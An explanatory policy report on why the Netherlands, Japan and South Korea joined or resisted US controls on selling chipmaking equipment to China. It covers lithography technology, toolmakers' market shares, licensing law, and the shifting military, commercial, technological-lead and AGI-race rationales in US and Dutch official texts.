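# Why the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea joined or resisted US controls on chipmaking equipment for China

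## Chipmaking machines, their makers and the rules on selling them to China

Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands build most of the complex machines used to make computer chips. In October 2022 the US government all but banned sales of the most advanced American machines to Chinese-owned factories, and it wanted its allies to do the same. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023. South Korea, a small maker of such equipment whose chip companies own large factories in China, has mostly not imposed similar controls.

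People disagree about why the three governments joined or resisted the controls. One view is that allies cooperate for military and security reasons, and that this has little to do with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. A further claim, based on this view, is that the alliance behind the controls would weaken if Washington changed its stated reason for them. Testing either claim requires some knowledge of what the machines do, who sells them and what the law allows a government to stop.

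### Making a chip

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. The factory builds circuits on the wafer in layers, repeating roughly the same cycle for each. A deposition machine coats the wafer with a thin film, and another machine spreads a light-sensitive chemical, the photoresist, on top. A lithography machine then shines light through a photomask, a plate carrying the circuit pattern, to print the pattern in the resist. An etching machine cuts that pattern into the film underneath. Cleaning machines strip off the leftover resist, and a polishing machine flattens the surface for the next layer. Throughout, inspection machines measure the features and look for defects, because a mistake in an early layer can ruin everything above it.

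Making chips takes more than a hundred different pieces of equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Factories also depend on the machines' makers for repairs, calibration, updates and spare parts.

The industry grades chips by "node", a figure in nanometres that roughly indicates how sophisticated a chip is, with smaller figures for newer chips. US rules treat processor chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below as advanced. The best chips on sale when the committee wrote were at 3 nanometres.

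Lithography largely determines how small a chip's features can be. The newest method uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The previous generation, immersion DUV, sends deep ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres through a film of water, which allows a finer focus than air does. A single exposure on an immersion machine is too coarse for the densest layers of an advanced chip. But a factory can use multiple patterning, which splits a dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and prints them in turn, slightly offset, so that each new set of lines falls in the gaps left by earlier ones. Each extra exposure requires more coating and etching, takes up machine time and adds another chance of misalignment. American Affairs notes that the technique also requires advanced deposition and etching machines, so China needs those as well as lithography machines.

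How far this workaround can go has been disputed from the start. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in early 2023, expressed doubt that older machines alone could make advanced chips in commercially competitive quantity and quality. By the end of 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for Huawei, although the Dutch government had stopped licensing EUV exports to China in 2019. How many advanced chips China can make is less certain. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a US government estimate that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and an outside estimate of 800,000 that relied on stockpiled memory.

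### Who makes the machines

Worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment came to $136.2 billion in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. The Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of EUV lithography machines, took $27.5 billion of that, about a fifth. The next largest suppliers were Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and KLA, an American firm that specialises in inspection. The House committee estimates that these five firms hold 80 to 85% of the market.

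CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the table's 2024 country shares in July 2025. The Chinese shares for 2025 come from its follow-up, *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026).

| Machines | Main non-Chinese makers | Leading countries' share of world sales, 2024 | China's share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon, Canon (Japan) | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | 0.2% |
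| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron, Kokusai (Japan); ASM International (Netherlands) | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11% | 9.8% |
| Dry etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | US 59%, Japan 29% | 10.2% (all etching and cleaning) |
| Polishing | Applied Materials (US) | US 60% | 12.6% |

These figures are rough. The House committee puts ASML's share of lithography at about 83%, while TrendForce (2025) puts it at about 94%. The country shares also assign each firm to its parent company's country. The Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET project behind the data, acknowledges this limitation. Mattson Technology, for example, is based in the United States but counts as Chinese because a Beijing company bought it in 2016. American, Japanese and Dutch firms also make tools through subsidiaries in other countries, so a country's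 market share is a poor guide to which government can stop a given shipment.

Japan matters more in chipmaking equipment than its share of the lithography market suggests. Its companies dominate the markets for machines that apply and develop photoresist and for electron-beam machines that make photomasks. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* gives Kokusai and Tokyo Electron a combined 84% of the market for one kind of furnace-like deposition tool, though its figures may be dated. South Korea has a much smaller role in making equipment. PSK, one of its better-known toolmakers, competes in the market for machines that strip photoresist. That market was worth about $300 million in 2024, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etching, and PSK's share of it fell by almost 13 percentage points between 2019 and 2024. South Korea matters more as a buyer, since Samsung and SK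 Hynix run large memory-chip factories in China.

All these firms have relied heavily on sales to China. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, which was 39% of their combined revenue. The share was 44% for Tokyo Electron and 36% for ASML and Applied Materials, according to the House committee findings reported in Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). ASML has since told investors to expect a share of about 20% for 2026, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Chinese factories are also buying more of their machines from domestic makers, which supplied roughly 35% of their equipment in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*.

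### How a government stops a sale

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item. The exporter applies, naming the goods, the buyer and the intended use. Officials may judge each application on its merits or start from a "presumption of denial", which in practice amounts to a ban.

A licence requirement can cover all sales of a type of machine to a country (a countrywide control) or only sales to named companies. It can also depend on how the buyer uses the machine. For example, under the US rules of October 2022, SMIC's factory for 14-nanometre chips lost access to nearly all American equipment, while its 28-nanometre factories could still buy general-purpose machines.

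How much a licence requirement restricts sales therefore depends on how officials apply it. The United States put SMIC on its Entity List, a register of restricted foreign buyers, in 2020 but kept granting licences to supply it. CSIS warned that if the Dutch government switched from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial, the change might never become public.

Most governments take their export control lists from international agreements. The main agreement for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, is the Wassenaar Arrangement. It dates from the 1990s, and its members include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Russia. Members agree on a common list, but each decides for itself whether to license an export.

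That list covered EUV machines but not immersion DUV machines. A lithography machine is covered if its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or if its "minimum resolvable feature size" is 45 nanometres or less. That size is the wavelength times 0.35, divided by the numerical aperture of the lens (roughly, how wide a cone of light it can focus). An immersion machine has a wavelength of exactly 193 nanometres and an aperture of up to 1.35, which gives a size of at least 50 nanometres, so it meets neither criterion. The formula also does not account for multiple patterning.

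Members could in theory have lowered the threshold, but changes need consensus, and the chance to make them usually comes once a year. Even in good conditions, an addition can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. Conditions were poor because Russia, under sanctions for invading Ukraine, had made clear that it would veto any reform. The founding document also rules out measures directed against a particular state, which made it poorly suited to a policy about China. Governments that wanted to act had to use national powers. The Netherlands relied on an EU provision that lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, and Japan relied on a 1949 foreign trade law.

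The United States has one further instrument that no ally can match, the foreign direct product rule. It applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software, or on equipment based on them. In December 2024 Washington extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines containing any US-origin chip, and it counted as US-origin any chip that American machines had helped to make. According to CSIS, that covers effectively every chip in the world. For example, if a South Korean firm builds an etching machine of a controlled type, and the machine contains a chip made with American deposition tools, the firm needs a licence from Washington to ship the machine to China.

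This is extraterritorial control, in which one state regulates exports from another's territory. Washington exempted 33 countries from the December 2024 expansion, including Japan and the Netherlands, which by then had countrywide controls of their own. South Korea was not on the list. Exemptions can also be withdrawn. The House committee recommended extending the rule to allied machines if the allies did not align their policies with America's. Any Dutch or Japanese decision to cooperate after 2022 has to be read with that possibility in mind.

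### Telling the reasons apart

Officials can make four broad arguments for controls, and a single document may mix several. The simplest way to tell them apart is by the harm the writer expects if the sale goes ahead.

The military rationale is that the equipment would help China's armed forces or weapons programmes. Arguments of this kind name a military use or user, such as nuclear weapons, missiles or the People's Liberation Army. An argument that mentions AI still belongs in this category if the feared harm is military, as when the House committee connects chip machines to the Chinese army's plans for "intelligentized" warfare.

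The economic-security rationale concerns harmful dependence on China, or the loss of an industry that a country regards as vital. It is usually expressed in terms of supply chains, reliance and indispensable companies. The typical bad outcome is a foreign supplier cutting off deliveries or a domestic champion failing. The argument need not mention the military.

The technological-lead rationale aims to keep the United States and its allies ahead in chips and AI generally. It can be recognized by a comparison in years or in generations of technology. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, gave a pure example in December 2023 when she said, "We're a couple years ahead of China," and promised that the United States would not let China catch up.

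The AGI-race rationale holds that the first state to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage, so a text should count as expressing it only if it refers to AGI (or a close equivalent such as superintelligence) and implies a point after which the loser cannot recover. The phrase "AI race" is not enough by itself, because a government can want to lead in AI indefinitely, as it might in aircraft engines, without believing that the contest will end.

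A government's stated reason for a policy can be clear and true without being what drove the policy. Officials write justifications partly to satisfy the law, as CSIS argues they did for the American rules of October 2022, whose published rationale discussed Chinese nuclear weapons and missiles at length. Many export-control powers apply only to weapons of mass destruction, so the drafters had to establish that link. CSIS thinks the link was real, and that stressing it also reminded the Dutch government of an EU provision it could use without a vote in parliament.

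Silence is equally hard to interpret. An official text that never mentions China may reflect a lack of concern or a fear of Chinese retaliation. CSIS thought such fear was probably why all sides said so little about the January 2023 agreement. Conduct is better evidence of why a government acted: what happened just before it did, which machines it left unrestricted, and whether it held its position once the drawbacks grew or the pressure eased.

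### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

- **7 October 2022:** The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- **October 2022:** Washington gives South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers one-year permissions to keep supplying their factories in China.
- **December 2022:** The United States adds the Chinese lithography firm SMEE and the memory maker YMTC to its Entity List.
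- **Late January 2023:** The Netherlands and Japan reach an understanding with the United States on equipment controls.
- **June 2023:** The Netherlands publishes its licence requirement for advanced equipment, in force from September.
- **23 July 2023:** Japan's licence requirement for 23 types of equipment takes effect.
- **October 2023:** The United States widens its controls on chips and equipment.
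- **October 2023:** Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China receive validated end-user status, a standing US permission to import controlled equipment.
- **September 2024:** The Netherlands extends its licence requirement to older immersion DUV machines.
- **2 December 2024:** The United States adds 140 companies to its Entity List and expands the foreign direct product rule.
- **January 2025:** The Netherlands announces licence requirements for more measuring and inspection equipment.
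- **20 January 2025:** The new Trump administration orders officials to find and close loopholes in export controls.
- **29 August 2025:** Washington announces the end of validated end-user status for Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories.
- **29 September 2025:** The United States extends Entity List restrictions to majority-owned affiliates of listed firms.
- **7 October 2025:** The House committee calls for much wider countrywide bans on equipment.
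- **November 2025:** Washington suspends the affiliates rule for a year.
- **December 2025:** Samsung and SK Hynix receive annual US approvals for 2026.
- **July 2026:** Lawmakers move to put the MATCH Act, a bill pressing allies to align their controls, into the annual US defence bill, as reported by Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.
- **22 July 2026:** The House passes its version of the defence bill, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).
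- **18 November 2026:** News breaks that the Dutch government finds the MATCH Act's reach over ASML unacceptable, as told by Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.
- **3 December 2026:** The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backs adding the chip bills to the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).
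- **8 December 2026:** The MATCH Act may slip into 2027, and the Dutch trade minister is heading to Washington to oppose it, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

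## What Washington said the controls were for

American officials gave military reasons for the equipment controls of 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, explained them in the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The opening pages link advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking machines to China's military modernization, including its weapons of mass destruction, and to human rights abuses.

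In this argument, AI is a means to these ends. BIS noted China's stated ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, but it described specific harms. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, to improve autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming, and to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. These uses all fall under the military rationale. BIS also objected to AI surveillance of Chinese citizens, a human rights concern that fits none of the four rationales.

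### The case against selling the machines

BIS made a separate case for restricting chipmaking equipment. It accepted that the machines have valuable commercial uses, in fields such as health care and transport, but pointed out they can also make chips for weapons. The Chinese government works to remove the barriers between civilian and military industry, a policy known as military-civil fusion, so American suppliers often cannot tell where a factory's chips will go. Existing rules on Americans' own activities generally applied only if they knew their work was contributing to a prohibited use. BIS therefore began requiring Americans to get a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when they cannot tell what the chips are for.

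The bureau then went well beyond military buyers, stating that China's ability to make such chips at home "would be contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". This follows from the earlier steps, because if nobody can separate military from civilian production, the only sure way to keep chips from weapons designers is to keep them from everyone. But the bureau thus used a military argument to justify controls on a whole national industry. An official who simply wanted to keep China behind would have asked for the same controls, so the breadth of the rule is poor evidence of motive.

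The evidence in the rule is uneven. BIS cited an April 2021 US intelligence assessment that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, and explained that modelling nuclear explosions takes a lot of computing power. It did not estimate how much worse that modelling would be without the newest chips. It also asserted, without giving an example, that China was making advanced chips for weapons systems.

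The 2018 Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the rule, requires the government to control Americans' activities related to a short list of dangers, mainly nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. That supports the CSIS view that the drafters stressed weapons partly to meet a legal requirement.

For the machines themselves, BIS used a vaguer legal ground, "regional stability". It said this let it act immediately, whereas another procedure in the 2018 act would have required a public comment period.

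BIS would presume denial for most licence applications, but it would review applications to supply Chinese factories case by case if the factory's owner had its headquarters in the United States or certain partner countries. This exception fits the military argument, since officials were evidently less worried about advanced chips being made in China than about who made them and for whom.

### Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible"

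Three weeks before the rule, the White House had given a different reason. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a technology conference on 16 September that the United States was giving up its "sliding scale" approach to export controls, under which it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). For technologies as foundational as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

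This is the technological-lead rationale, and the change he described has a large practical effect. Under a sliding scale, controls loosen automatically, because exporters can sell the machines for an older generation once American factories have moved two generations ahead. If the aim is the largest possible lead, American progress doesn't trigger any loosening, and a threshold set in 2022 can stay in place while the lead grows.

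Sullivan connected the lead to military power, calling computing a driver of military modernization. He praised the controls that the United States and its allies had imposed on Russia, saying they had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could be a "new strategic asset" to use against adversaries. But he named no Chinese weapon or military user. He listed AI alongside microelectronics and quantum computing, and did not mention AGI.

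Covington's *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) described the rules that followed the speech as a new approach to "technology containment" that Sullivan had previewed. The law firm's reading is plausible, and it does not make the military case a pretext, since an official can want the largest possible lead because he expects a war to depend on computing. Still, from the first month allied governments could find two public American reasons for the controls, one about weapons and one about staying ahead, and the second had no obvious limit.

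### The diffusion rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration combined the two reasons in a single regulation, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. The rule covered AI chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models (weights are the numbers a model learns in training). It did not add controls on chipmaking machines, but it was Washington's fullest official explanation of why AI hardware needed controlling.

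The rule sorted countries into tiers. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that 18 close allies and partners could buy chips without restriction. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea were among them. Most other countries faced a cap equivalent to 50,000 advanced processors, although small orders did not count towards it. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement to align its export controls and other policies with those of the United States.

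Companies with the most trusted status could build data centres abroad within limits set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). They had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States.

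Officials justified the controls partly by the harm that hostile users could do. In its 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that advanced models could support military and intelligence work, help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and assist cyberattacks and mass surveillance. This rationale is broader than the military one because it includes misuse by terrorists and criminals.

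The same text also includes the rationale of keeping a technological lead. BIS gave it a legal basis by quoting the 2018 act, under which national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. This weakens the idea that the law forces officials to write about weapons, because Congress had already made leadership part of national security. BIS could have relied on that rationale more openly in 2022.

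Washington also made an economic argument. The White House wanted to avoid "offshoring" AI and said that the world's AI should run "on American rails". This reverses the economic-security rationale of avoiding dependence on other countries, since the United States wanted them to depend on it.

Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. Someone who believed in a decisive race to AGI would also want this, but neither the White House fact sheet nor the BIS announcement contains the term "AGI", and the officials quoted in them did not describe a point at which the contest would end.

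On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce Biden's AI diffusion rule, so companies never had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". It still promised to keep AI technology from adversaries, and said its aim was "global AI dominance". The new administration thus dropped Biden's method but kept, and even raised, the ambition to lead.

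According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent a replacement for the diffusion rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect, although the government was acting as if it were gone. The decision also held that the announcement that the diffusion rule would not be enforced was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

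### The AI Action Plan and allies that backfill

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump White House published in July 2025, opens by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It compares this to the space race and says that America and its allies must win.

The plan belongs mainly under the technological-lead rationale, with a good deal of commercial ambition mixed in, although it sounds like the AGI-race rationale. According to the plan, the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. A country can hold more or less of these advantages, and can win some of them back later. The plan does not mention AGI. Its space-race comparison does suggest a finishing line, but the plan does not claim that the side that comes second will be unable to recover.

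The plan is stricter than Biden's rules on chipmaking equipment. It recommends new controls on the sub-systems inside the machines, many of which neither Washington nor its allies yet restricted. The stated reason is to prevent adversaries from using American innovations "in ways that undermine our national security". The chapter on equipment does not name any weapon or Chinese military programme, whereas the justification given in 2022 was much more detailed.

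Under the plan, Washington should encourage allies to follow US controls and not to "backfill", meaning to sell buyers what another country's controls have denied them. If allies backfill anyway, the plan recommends using the foreign direct product rule and "secondary tariffs" to bring them into line. It also proposes a diplomatic strategy to "induce key allies" to adopt matching controls, and agreements among smaller groups of countries so that policy does not depend on treaty bodies alone. Another aim is to "level the playing field between U.S. and allied controls", which suggests a commercial grievance, since an American toolmaker that has lost its Chinese customers does not want a foreign competitor to pick them up.

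The plan recommends policy actions but does not bind exporters or allies, and BIS would have to write a rule before controlling any sub-system. It gives allies little new argument for why the machines are dangerous, but it clearly states what might happen if they keep selling them.

The plan also called for exporting American AI, from chips to applications, to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, saw this as a marked departure from the Biden administration, which had relied heavily on restricting chip exports to protect America's lead.

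### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The clearest example of the AGI-race rationale in an official American text comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and is outside the executive branch. The first of the 32 recommendations in its annual report of 19 November 2024, as quoted by MeriTalk, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission said such systems "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

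The recommendation uses the term, treats AGI as something a state acquires, and compares the effort to building the atomic bomb. The comparison implies that the first state to acquire AGI would gain a decisive advantage, but the history is less clear-cut, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

The recommendation had no legal force. Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) described the annual report as a roadmap for Congress. The commission wanted the United States to build AGI first. The recommendation did not propose an export control, and an American research programme would not by itself require any ally to stop selling machines. A lawmaker could connect the two by making the separate argument that China needs the machines to compete in the same race.

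### Selling AI chips to China for a share of the revenue

Washington departed furthest from its 2022 reasoning in its policy on chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports to China of Nvidia's H20, an AI processor designed to stay within earlier US limits. It reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*), and later agreed to sales of the considerably more powerful H200.

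Washington's public reasons for allowing chip sales to China were mostly economic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough chips to keep them reliant on American technology, while holding back the best ones. He also linked the H20 decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. When President Trump announced the H200 sales on social media in December 2025, he said they would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, under conditions that protected national security.

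The government also wanted a share of the revenue from Nvidia's chips for China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House committees that the administration had first proposed 50%. He suggested 15% and eventually accepted 25%, according to hearing transcripts reported in BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). A payment does not make a chip less useful to an army, so officials either thought the military risk was small or were willing to weigh it against money.

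These decisions are hard to reconcile with the 2022 rule, in which BIS restricted advanced chips because of their military uses. They are also hard to reconcile with the Action Plan, which appeared in the same month as the H20 reversal and called denying advanced computing power to adversaries a matter of national security. An AGI race explains them least well, because a government that believed the first state to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage would have little reason to license hundreds of thousands of powerful AI chips to its main rival. The sales more closely resemble the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected, because the H200 belongs to an older generation than Nvidia's best chips, and selling it still keeps China some way behind.

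Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been only "minimal exports" of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Yet The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

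Beijing was part of the obstacle because it issued import licences case by case. The technology companies ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of H200 chips under that system in August, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company was thought to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

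By early December 2026 the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese companies, but sales were still very small. BigGo Finance also reports that Washington had been tightening its controls again since mid-November, including those on data centres in third countries that rent computing power to Chinese users. So H200 sales were still allowed, but officials were restricting other ways for Chinese users to get the same computing power.

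### How far the reasons moved

Both administrations wanted to stay ahead of China, but the military argument became less prominent and Washington became more willing to set it aside. In 2022 BIS tied its controls to nuclear weapons, missiles and the Chinese army. By 2025 officials more often spoke of dominance, market share and American jobs, and they were prepared to license sales to China of AI chips that the earlier reasoning would have ruled out.

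The shift was smaller for chipmaking equipment. The Trump administration proposed extending the controls on machines even as it loosened those on chips. This combination makes commercial and technological sense, because a China that can buy American chips but cannot make its own remains a customer. But it gives an ally with its own toolmakers reason to ask whether joining the controls protects its security or American chip sales.

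None of these texts made AGI the legal ground for a control on equipment. BIS restricted the machines on grounds of regional stability, under a statute that covers weapons and technological leadership, and the one official body that openly called for a race to AGI had no power to regulate exports. Some officials may still have had AGI in mind, and the best hint of this is the diffusion rule's concern with where companies train the largest models. But Washington never officially asked the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea to restrict machines for the sake of an AGI race. The rationale they faced shifted from military danger towards commercial advantage, so their conduct since 2025 can show how they responded to that shift, but it is only indirect evidence of how they would respond to an argument about AGI.

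## The Dutch government's stated reasons

Dutch ministers gave security as their reason for controlling chipmaking machines, but used the word to cover more than weapons. On 8 March 2023 Liesje Schreinemacher, the minister for foreign trade, wrote to parliament that exporters would soon need a licence for some advanced equipment. In the letter, which is in the lower house's file on arms export policy, *Wapenexportbeleid* (Tweede Kamer, 2023), she named three aims: to keep Dutch goods from contributing to undesirable end uses, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction; to avoid undesirable long-term strategic dependence; and to preserve Dutch technological leadership.

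The aim about end use is military, and the one about dependence concerns economic security. The aim of technological leadership is harder to classify. Sullivan meant an American lead over rivals, while Schreinemacher meant the position of Dutch industry, and she did not see China as the only threat to it. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*, or question hour, of 22 November 2022, she warned that if the EU negotiated with Washington as a bloc, it might end up giving DUV technology away to the Americans. She was worried about losing a vital industry, so the leadership aim is closer to economic security than to Sullivan's argument.

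Schreinemacher had already listed the three aims in a letter of 1 December 2022 (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2022). She explained that the cabinet had adopted them on 18 December 2020 and told parliament in confidence the same day. She argued that the usual export checks, which look for links to weapons of mass destruction, conventional military use and human rights abuses, were inadequate for chip technology because chips go into everything from fridges to military equipment. Officials would therefore weigh each sale against all three aims, and the balance between them could change over time. In principle, they could refuse a licence for a sale to a purely civilian factory if they thought it would leave the Netherlands dangerously dependent on a foreign supplier.

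The Dutch gave these reasons almost two years before the American rules of October 2022, so they did not invent them to fit those rules. US lobbying may still have prompted them, since American officials had been lobbying The Hague about ASML since 2018. Schreinemacher wrote in March 2023 that advances in technology and talks with international partners had shown the need for more controls.

### Public security as the legal ground

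Since Russia could block changes to the Wassenaar list, Schreinemacher relied on Article 9 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, which lets a member state ban or require licences for exports of items not on the common EU list, for reasons of public security or human rights. A Dutch decree gives this power to the trade minister, who can use it by ministerial order. The government needed neither a new law nor the consent of other EU members, although it had to notify them and the European Commission.

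A minister relying on Article 9 had good reason to write about weapons, much as the American drafters did in 2022, because keeping a technological lead and avoiding dependence are not obviously matters of public security. In Schreinemacher's explanatory note to the June 2023 regulation, published in the Staatscourant (the government gazette) under the title *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), almost all the reasoning concerns advanced weapons. She added one sentence on other risks, writing that uncontrolled exports could have significant long-term implications for the public security of the Netherlands and its allies. She did not specify these implications, but if the aims about dependence and leadership entered the legal text, this sentence is the most likely place.

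Article 10 allowed other EU countries to apply the Dutch list to their own exports, but no member state had yet done this with another's list. Schreinemacher doubted that many would, because few have companies that make such machines. In September 2025 the Commission added several of the Dutch items, including the most precise immersion DUV machines, to the common EU list. The Dutch government then took them off its own list in November, as state secretary Aukje de Vries explained in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). Older immersion machines and much of the measuring and inspection equipment stayed on the national list, so the Netherlands still relies on its own judgement of public security for those items.

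### Why the rules name no country

Neither the March 2023 letter nor any of the regulations mentions China. When Derk Jan Eppink, an MP for the right-wing party JA21, asked why, Schreinemacher replied that Dutch export control policy is country-neutral (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21)*, 2023). Exporters need a licence for every destination outside the EU, and officials consider the country, the product, its possible uses and the end user. Eppink suggested that a clear line would leave fewer grey areas, and Schreinemacher answered that two sales to the same country can carry different risks.

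Her successor, Reinette Klever, made the same argument about firms. When an MP asked in 2024 whether the government wanted to restrict ASML's exports to China, she said it did not, because the controls apply to products and not to companies (Tweede Kamer, 2024). In June 2026 Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, by then trade minister, told MPs that neutrality follows from the EU dual-use regulation, in an answer published on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications site.

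Ministers were more direct about China when they spoke. In the November 2022 question hour, Schreinemacher said that EU countries widely shared Dutch concerns about China, for both national and economic security. But not naming China in the rules had practical advantages. In March 2023 the Chinese ambassador warned the Dutch cabinet about the controls. Schreinemacher then told MPs in the letter *China* (2023) that the measures were country-neutral and that she was discussing them with Beijing. She also noted that trade with China was worth €73 billion in 2021 and that the Chinese market would remain an important source of income for Dutch companies.

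Trade law may have been another consideration. In December 2022 China complained to the World Trade Organization about the new American rules, and two MPs from D66, a liberal party in the governing coalition, asked whether the Netherlands should expect a similar complaint. Ministers refused to speculate but pointed out that WTO rules allow exceptions for national security, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma (beiden D66)* (2022). A security measure that covers every destination is probably easier to defend than one openly aimed at a single rival. Ministers never said that they avoided naming China for such reasons, but they had enough of them that the omission is poor evidence about which country worried them.

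### How the reasons changed between 2022 and 2025

The Netherlands introduced its licence requirement in 2023 and extended it twice in the following 18 months. Each time the minister explained why.

| Text | Harm the minister described | References to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, December 2022 | Military use and weapons of mass destruction; dependence; loss of technological leadership and Western standards | One, in a description of the American rules |
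| Letter, March 2023 | Military use and weapons of mass destruction; long-term dependence; loss of technological leadership | None |
| Regulation, June 2023 | Advanced military applications, weapon systems and weapons of mass destruction; unspecified long-term risks to the Netherlands and its allies | None |
| Extension, September 2024 | Advanced military applications | None |
| Extension, January 2025 | Advanced military applications; "undesirable (military) end use" | None |

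None of these texts mentions AGI or describes AI as a danger, even as a military tool. The only reference to AI, from December 2022, explains that Washington had restricted chip technology with uses in fields such as AI. (The apparent "AI" in the technical annexes is "Al", the chemical symbol for aluminium.) The law did not prevent Dutch ministers from making the military argument about AI that BIS made in 2022, because public security is a broad enough ground to cover it. They may have preferred to describe military uses in general terms, or they may not have wanted to echo Washington.

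Alexander Hammelburg, one of the two D66 MPs, proposed adding an analysis of security threats five, ten or twenty years ahead to the criteria for judging exports of chip technology. The cabinet could have used such a criterion to express any concern about a race to AGI. In September 2023 Schreinemacher declined to add it, in another letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), because officials already looked ahead when they applied the existing aims. She did not say what they expected to find, so her answer is not evidence that the government was concerned about advanced AI, though it may have been privately.

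Both ministers also cited the country's responsibility. In *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023), Schreinemacher's ministry explained that the country's leading position in the field gave it an extra duty to prevent harm. But ministers stressed that they were restricting as little as possible. Schreinemacher called the choice of machines "surgical" and expected the first regulation to produce 24 licence applications initially and about 20 a year after that.

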